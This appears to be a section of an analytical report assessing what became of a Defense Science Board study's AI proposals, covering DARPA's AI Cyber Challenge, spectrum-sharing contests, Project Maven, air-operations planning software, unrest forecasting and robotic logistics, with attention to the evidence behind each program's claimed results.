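
The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, moved from purpose-built programs to real open-source software of the kind hospitals and utilities use. Teams could also use large language models, which did not exist in 2016. Seven finalists from a field of 42 ran their systems for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software, and the systems also found some that nobody had planted. The table combines all seven teams' results.

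| Flaws in the final | Found | Patched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws, out of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, as DARPA announced in August 2025 | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, as Zhang and colleagues counted in 2026 | 25 | 12 |

The first two rows come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent in the semifinal, then found 86 percent and patched 68 percent in the final a year later. (The 68 percent is 43 of all 63 planted flaws, though DARPA in one place describes it as a share of the flaws found.) The average cost per task was $152, which appears to cover running the systems but not the years of work to build them. Teams submitted patches after an average of 45 minutes. Each team had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and the top three won $4 million,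 $3 million and $1.5 million.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the teams' code and the contest's records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning Team Atlanta, but they do not simply praise the winner. They concluded that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Two strong teams largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. A single standard technique could find about half of the planted flaws, so a system that applied ordinary methods without breaking down could have finished in the top three.

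They also found that many patches were wrong in ways automatic tests did not catch. About 16 and 21 percent of the patches from the two highest-scoring teams were incorrect. When Zhang and colleagues tried two general-purpose repair tools on the same flaws, 38 and 46 percent of the patches that passed every automatic check failed an expert's review. Some of these patches stopped a program from crashing without fixing the cause, and others changed what the program did. A system responding to a live attack may have to install a patch without the review a software maintainer could otherwise give it.

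The AI Cyber Challenge resembles Project 6 less closely than its predecessor did, because the systems had no live opponent to defend against. It might still have prevented more harm than a faster response would have. The Defense Science Board noted that many victims had been attacked through published flaws whose patches they had not installed. But this also limits what automatic repair can achieve, since a patch protects only the people who install it.

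### Sharing the radio spectrum

Radios, radars, drones and jammers compete for the same range of frequencies. When the board wrote its report, military planners assigned most frequencies by hand and in advance. Fixed assignments keep friendly systems from interfering with each other, but they leave frequencies idle when their assigned users aren't transmitting, and they can't adapt when an enemy starts jamming.

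Project 4 would have replaced centrally assigned frequencies with central rules for sharing them. Suppose a drone is sending video on a frequency that a nearby jammer needs for a few seconds. Under fixed assignments, a planner would have had to foresee the conflict. Under the board's approach, commanders would set priorities beforehand and the two systems would negotiate. The drone might move to another frequency until the jammer had finished.

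The project had two parts, meant to run at the same time and inform each other. In the first, Army, Air Force and Navy technical centres would spend $400 million over five years on local prototypes. Each service would show at least two systems, in different places and on different missions, sharing frequencies without interference. In the second, DARPA would spend $180 million over three years on methods for coordinating thousands of systems, including those of allies, across a whole theatre of war. These methods would also have to account for hostile systems, which could not be expected to cooperate.

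DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (2016–2019) tested the idea of negotiation. Teams wrote software for radios that had to share a band with other teams' radios without a human planner. DARPA built a test facility for the challenge, Colosseum, which imitated how radio signals travel through a city, a shopping mall or a wildfire. Hill (2018), in *Jammers, wildfires and malls*, put its size at 256 radio units. US Ignite, a non-profit that helps run wireless research sites, counted 128 radios with two antennas each, which is probably the same equipment.

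The scoring rewarded cooperation. In the deciding round of the 2018 event, each match had five teams with ten radios each. Every team first received its own fixed slice of the spectrum, and its performance there became its baseline. DARPA then removed the divisions, and a team succeeded only if it and the other four all beat their baselines. Six of the 15 teams succeeded within five attempts and shared $750,000.

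Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. DARPA (2019) announced that GatorWings, a team of University of Florida students and professors, won the $2 million first prize by one point. Its radios used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2019) reported that the competitors fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as existing methods could.

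That is a strong result for radios designed to cooperate, which also shared a common language that DARPA had designed for exchanging information. The 2018 event surprised teams with increasingly sophisticated jammers, but teams did not have to coordinate electronic attacks of their own, which was one of the board's aims. The contest also did not test existing military radars and radios, which would be much harder to replace than a contestant's software.

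The challenge was a parallel program to DARPA's part of Project 4, since the announcement of the result does not mention the Summer Study and DARPA had already held a spectrum contest in 2014. It is not a substitute for the larger part, in which each service would have made its own equipment negotiate the use of spectrum. After the final, Colosseum moved to Northeastern University for civilian research, and some of the teams planned to try their software on standard 5G equipment in Salt Lake City. Those plans could bring the technology closer to everyday use, but they do not show how far the armed forces have since moved away from fixed spectrum assignments.

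## What became of the proposals for intelligence, planning and logistics?

The remaining six proposals were mostly for software to help people notice things and make plans. Two dealt with intelligence that arrived faster than anyone could read it, two with planning and forecasting, and two with supplies. Project Maven, a later program, overlaps with several of them and had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

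### Deciding what an aircraft should send

In Iraq and Afghanistan the US military flew cameras that could watch wide areas continuously. The cameras improved faster than the radio links that carried their pictures to the ground, and analysts still reviewed the video by eye even though little of it was relevant. Under Project 2, software on the aircraft would have selected the footage worth sending.

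The Defense Science Board described three levels of such software. The first identifies an object, such as a truck, and the direction it is moving. The second works out how objects are related, for example that six trucks belong to one unit. The third estimates the unit's intentions and how dangerous it is. Each successive level saves more of the link's capacity, since a line of text can replace minutes of video. But each also involves more interpretation, which people on the ground can't check against footage they never received. The board wanted to keep the full recordings, mainly so engineers could retrain the software later.

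DARPA and Air Force laboratories would have spent $80 million over three years adapting software that already worked in ground stations. The test aircraft would be unmanned and the size of a business jet, and it would send only as much data as a link could carry in wartime conditions. The project would end with the aircraft looking for surface-to-air missiles in Red Flag, a large Air Force exercise.

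The board's standard was a likelihood above 90 percent that the transmission would include information about a target. An aircraft could leave out as many as nine of 100 targets and still pass, and nobody on the ground would know which ones. The standard did not cover false alarms, though the narrow link would limit them somewhat, because an aircraft that sent too many useless pictures would have no room for the useful ones.

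### Reading captured phones and computers

Project 3 concerned the phones, tablets and computers that special operations forces bring back from raids. Specialists at the time extracted mainly text and data about files, and getting intelligence from a large haul could take weeks or months. The board wanted results in hours or days, while they could still affect the operation.

Commercial software could already translate speech, recognise words in scanned pages and analyse photographs. The new tool would combine the results into a map of who knew whom. For example, one phone might hold a photograph of two men, a second phone might hold a message that gives one of them a nickname, and a laptop might hold a recording in which someone uses that nickname while discussing a meeting. An analyst examining one device at a time could easily miss the connection. The tool would link all three items to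 one person and add a note about the meeting.

Two people may share a nickname, so a link could be mistaken, and a mistake could be serious because the results were meant to guide further raids. The board expected human analysts to look at the output but set no accuracy target for the links, although it had set one for Project 2's transmissions. It estimated that a prototype would cost $20 million to $30 million. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command would try it out on material they already held.

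### Project Maven

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had the idea of using AI to go through drone video, according to Lawfare. One of his colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, and it impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense behind the Third Offset.

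Work set up the project in April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start by helping analysts with drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, and to add software to existing programs in 90-day sprints. The team began with 38 classes of objects. The Department of Defense said that year that the goal was for one analyst to do two or three times as much work.

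Maven was very close to the kind of demonstration the board had recommended. Its early budget was about $70 million, slightly less than the estimate for Project 2, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its developers kept revising prototypes while users tested them. But Work justified the project by citing "numerous studies" without naming any. The Summer Study may well have been one of them, since it had influenced him. Maven counts as a parallel program because there is no explicit link to the study and the idea came from Cukor.

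Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Gentile and colleagues saw some irony in a Third Offset showpiece driving away a leading civilian technology company, since the strategy depended on such companies. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map and helps commanders choose and order strikes. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

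Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre. A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had increased demand (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy secretary ordered the department to make the system a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. The 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for it and a related platform. Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

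The best public evidence of the system's benefits comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting staff of about 20 people performed as well as a staff of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a huge saving in labour, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. During the Iran war the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day. These figures measure speed and staffing. CSIS also say the system does not sacrifice analytical rigour, but they give no error rates to support this. A faster process can produce more mistakes in a day even if each decision is as careful as before.

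Maven solved only part of the problem behind Project 2. It greatly reduced the shortage of analysts, but according to CSIS, its models label video feeds for people to review on a screen, so the video still has to reach those people. The board wanted the aircraft to keep working when the link could not carry the video.

Maven overlaps less with Project 3. Special Operations Command, one of the two bodies the board wanted to lead Project 3, had an important role in Maven, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. Maven Smart System can also analyse documents that users upload, and it has a tool that speeds up decisions about what to share with allies. The board had asked for something similar so that intelligence from captured devices could reach partners quickly. But Project 3 called for a system to link the photographs, recordings and messages on a captured phone, which a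 tool for documents does not do, so Maven is at most a partial parallel.

Maven has also run into a problem that the board wanted modular software to ease, the difficulty of replacing a supplier. Until 2026 its language models came from a single company, Anthropic. During a contract renegotiation, Anthropic refused to remove terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said that other models could not easily replace Claude on classified networks.

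### Planning a day of air operations in an hour

Recommendation 26 was about the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft to missions for one day of a campaign. At the time of the study, a large operation needed as many as 40 to 50 planners, who worked for 12 hours with unconnected software tools. They had to finish 24 hours before the flying began so that others could turn the plan into a formal order and each unit could prepare its missions.

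That made the information behind a plan at least 36 hours old when the first aircraft took off. Commanders had already worked around the delay in the Iraq war by sending aircraft to assigned areas without fixed targets, and almost 80 percent of the targets they struck were outside the formal process. The board thought this would not be enough against a country such as China or Russia. A clever opponent could begin one operation as a decoy, wait until the American plan was fixed, and then switch to another.

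The goal was to produce a new plan and order within one hour of identifying the targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory would spend the first year defining an open architecture, meaning published standards that let different companies' software work together. At least two teams would then compete about every 18 months, with deadlines of perhaps 12 hours, then six, then one. The winner would receive a prize, and the lead companies could choose new subcontractors afterwards. The last test would be at Red Flag, with fighters, tankers, transports and reconnaissance aircraft in the same plan.

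The board warned that a better planning tool would not shorten the process by itself, because workflow and staffing would also have to change. If software cut the 12 hours of planning to one but everybody else kept the old schedule, the information would still be 25 hours old at takeoff, instead of 36. To gain much more, the units would have to prepare their missions faster or accept changes while preparing. The board proposed planning throughout the operation, with software constantly comparing the plan to events and suggesting changes when they diverged.

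Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit founded in 2017, began with the smaller problem of scheduling refuelling flights. Planners at the air operations centre in Qatar were doing this on a whiteboard, which the unit's Jigsaw application replaced. By 2021 the centre was using a wider set of Kessel Run tools to produce its daily orders. These tools saved planners a lot of copying and checking, and replaced some very old software. The board had wanted software to generate the plan, but people still did most of the planning.

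In a 2025 series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the Air Force tested software that generates options. Major General Robert Claude said that in one experiment software proposed courses of action within seconds, while people took about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's proposals were unworkable. The Air Force reported better results from a later experiment, in which the best software was up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods and 97 percent of its solutions were viable. Human teams in that experiment took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their solutions were viable.

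Those results are impressive, but they compare the best of several programs with people in general. They also concern single battle-management problems. A master plan has hundreds of assignments that depend on each other, so a 3 percent failure rate could still leave a number of flaws for planners to find. One missing tanker can ground several other missions. None of the DASH experiments produced a full daily plan and order, so none met the one-hour goal.

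In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, a contract for Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help draft military plans and test them in simulated wars. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Their staffs plan whole campaigns, so Thunderforge could succeed without speeding up the daily air order.

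Kessel Run, DASH and Thunderforge are parallel programs. DASH comes closest to the board's format because it put competing companies through repeated trials. The department has been weaker at learning from such trials. As CSIS notes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in April 2025 that the military had duplicated work in its wider effort to connect its command systems and had limited awareness of the lessons from earlier experiments.

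### Forecasting social movements

Recommendation 22 was the most ambitious of the six. The board regretted that the United States had not anticipated the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. It wanted software that would explain emerging movements abroad and estimate how they would respond to American actions.

Systems for forecasting unrest already existed. One Defense Department program made monthly forecasts of instability for individual countries, and a Virginia Tech system could warn of protests about seven days ahead. Both relied on correlations, or patterns that had tended to come before unrest, whereas the board wanted causal models, which represent what produces it.

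If protests in a country usually follow a rise in online complaints about bread prices, a correlational model can use the complaints to forecast a protest. But an official couldn't use it to work out whether cheaper bread would prevent one. The official might even conclude from it that deleting the complaints would help, although people would be just as hungry. A causal model would connect prices to hunger, hunger to anger and anger to protest, so that the official could test what happens if one of those links changes. It would also have to allow for people changing their behaviour in response to the official.

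The Defense Science Board thought causal models would also do better with rare events such as coups, because building them would require understanding what leads to a coup rather than having many examples. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the obvious source of that understanding is past coups.

DARPA would spend about $75 million over four years. Much of the work would go into a test range, a simulated society run by government social scientists and supplied with real data about recent events. The board also hoped to stop the government paying repeatedly for the same data. One program manager told the board that there were probably more than 100 separate federal contracts for Twitter data.

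Teams would first qualify on historical events. The organisers might withhold everything about the war in Ukraine from the training data, then give each system information that stopped just before the fighting began. To pass, a system would only have to include the real outcome among those it listed as likely, so a poor system could pass by listing enough outcomes. Developers would also know how the war had started and could let that shape their designs, perhaps unintentionally.

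The prize rounds would cover events still in progress. One prize would go to the system that explained the causes most clearly and persuasively, with evidence, and another to the one that listed the possible outcomes most completely. Government users would help choose the winners. But a persuasive explanation may be wrong. Officials are likely to find an account convincing if it fits what they already believe, so rewarding persuasiveness will encourage teams to supply accounts that fit those beliefs.

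The board could have held back some of the money until events had played out, then used it to reward the systems that had given the highest probabilities to what happened. That would have been an improvement only for the forecasts, because knowing that a government fell does not prove why it fell, and nobody can test whether it would have survived if bread had been cheaper.

DARPA's Ground Truth program, announced in 2017, got around this by using artificial societies. One group of teams built simulations whose inhabitants behaved according to hidden rules. Other teams studied the simulations as social scientists study real societies, collecting data and running experiments to work out the rules, predict what would happen and recommend interventions. Because the organisers knew the rules, they could mark every answer, including those about causes.

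Evaluators at Sandia National Laboratories found some evidence that teams did worse in more complex societies and better when they understood the causes. They found no evidence that having more data helped. The finding about causes supports the board's preference for causal models, but the finding about data casts some doubt on its confidence in massive datasets. Both come from a small number of teams and from worlds much simpler than a real country. Ground Truth, a parallel program, tested research methods rather than building the warning system the board wanted.

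### Learning from earlier supply plans

Project 9 was the cheapest of the fifteen proposals, at $10 million over two years. The Naval Supply Systems Command would add planning software to its supply system, which already held some historical data. The Defense Science Board chose the Navy because ships at sea are hard to resupply.

The main idea was to record why planners made their choices. Suppose a planner sent engine parts through a distant port because the crane at the nearer one was broken. If the records show only the route, software that learns from them may keep recommending the distant port for years. If they also include the reason, the cost and the planner's comments, the software can treat the detour as an exception. This would be particularly useful in the military, where people change jobs often and take their knowledge with them. Eventually the software was supposed to make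 some decisions itself, such as moving critical supplies closer to where people would need them.

The board also described predictive maintenance, in which sensors on a machine help forecast when a part will fail. Airlines were already using it for engines. It covers only one of the things Project 9 had to anticipate, since sensors on machines can't forecast other needs, such as a sudden rise in the amount of food a unit requires. In December 2022, long after the department had told the armed forces to use predictive maintenance, the Government Accountability Office reported that they had made limited progress and were not consistently tracking whether it worked.

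More general supply software has arrived recently. Maven Smart System now handles some logistics, readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and the war with Iran showed that the department needed better information about its munitions. Terrill (2026) reported in September, in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, that the Army had awarded Palantir $48.1 million for software to manage ammunition. That contract is worth nearly five times the board's estimate for Project 9.

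These are also parallel programs, and they are not yet complete. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was very good at using data tactically but not at connecting its supply chains. Stanley wanted to know what the department should do now to prepare for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. The board had hoped to show the Navy a working answer to a similar question within two years.

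### A warehouse that can move

Under Project 10, the Army would have built a robotic warehouse that it could pack up and send abroad with a unit. The board's main evidence was that a company had moved a whole robotic warehouse in 48 hours. The board said similar operations took infantry units 144 hours. The company's workers wrapped the shelves in plastic with the goods still on them, unbolted the robot stations and chargers, and shipped everything. At the new site they put stickers on the floor to guide the robots, which then moved the shelves into place.

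The comparison is encouraging but not very strong. The board took the commercial example from an article in a section of Forbes that carried the name of CIT, a finance company, and gave no source for the infantry figure. The company in that example was also moving into a building suitable for the robots, whereas an Army unit in an unstable country may first have to find a flat floor and reliable electricity. Even in commercial conditions, setting up a robotic warehouse for the first time took three to six months.

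The study is inconsistent about how much labour the robots save. In one place it says they made Amazon's warehouse workers about four times as productive, and in another that they reduced the number of workers by about a quarter. If workers were four times as productive, the same amount of work would require three quarters fewer of them. The difference matters because the board wanted, among other benefits, to put fewer people in danger.

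The plan itself was cautious. The Army's Combined Arms Support Command would first measure how its warehouses were performing, then build the robotic one at Fort Lee in Virginia, train a core group of logisticians and take the system to a training exercise. The cost would be $30 million over three years. (The board placed the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Drum in New York, but it is in Louisiana.)

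The closest military trials involved "smart warehouses" connected by 5G. In October 2019 the Defense Department named a Marine Corps logistics base in Georgia and a naval base in San Diego as test sites, and it awarded the contracts a year later. These parallel programs addressed the automation half of the proposal, but both warehouses were at permanent bases in the United States, so the trials did not test whether soldiers could take a warehouse apart, ship it and have it running again in 48 hours.
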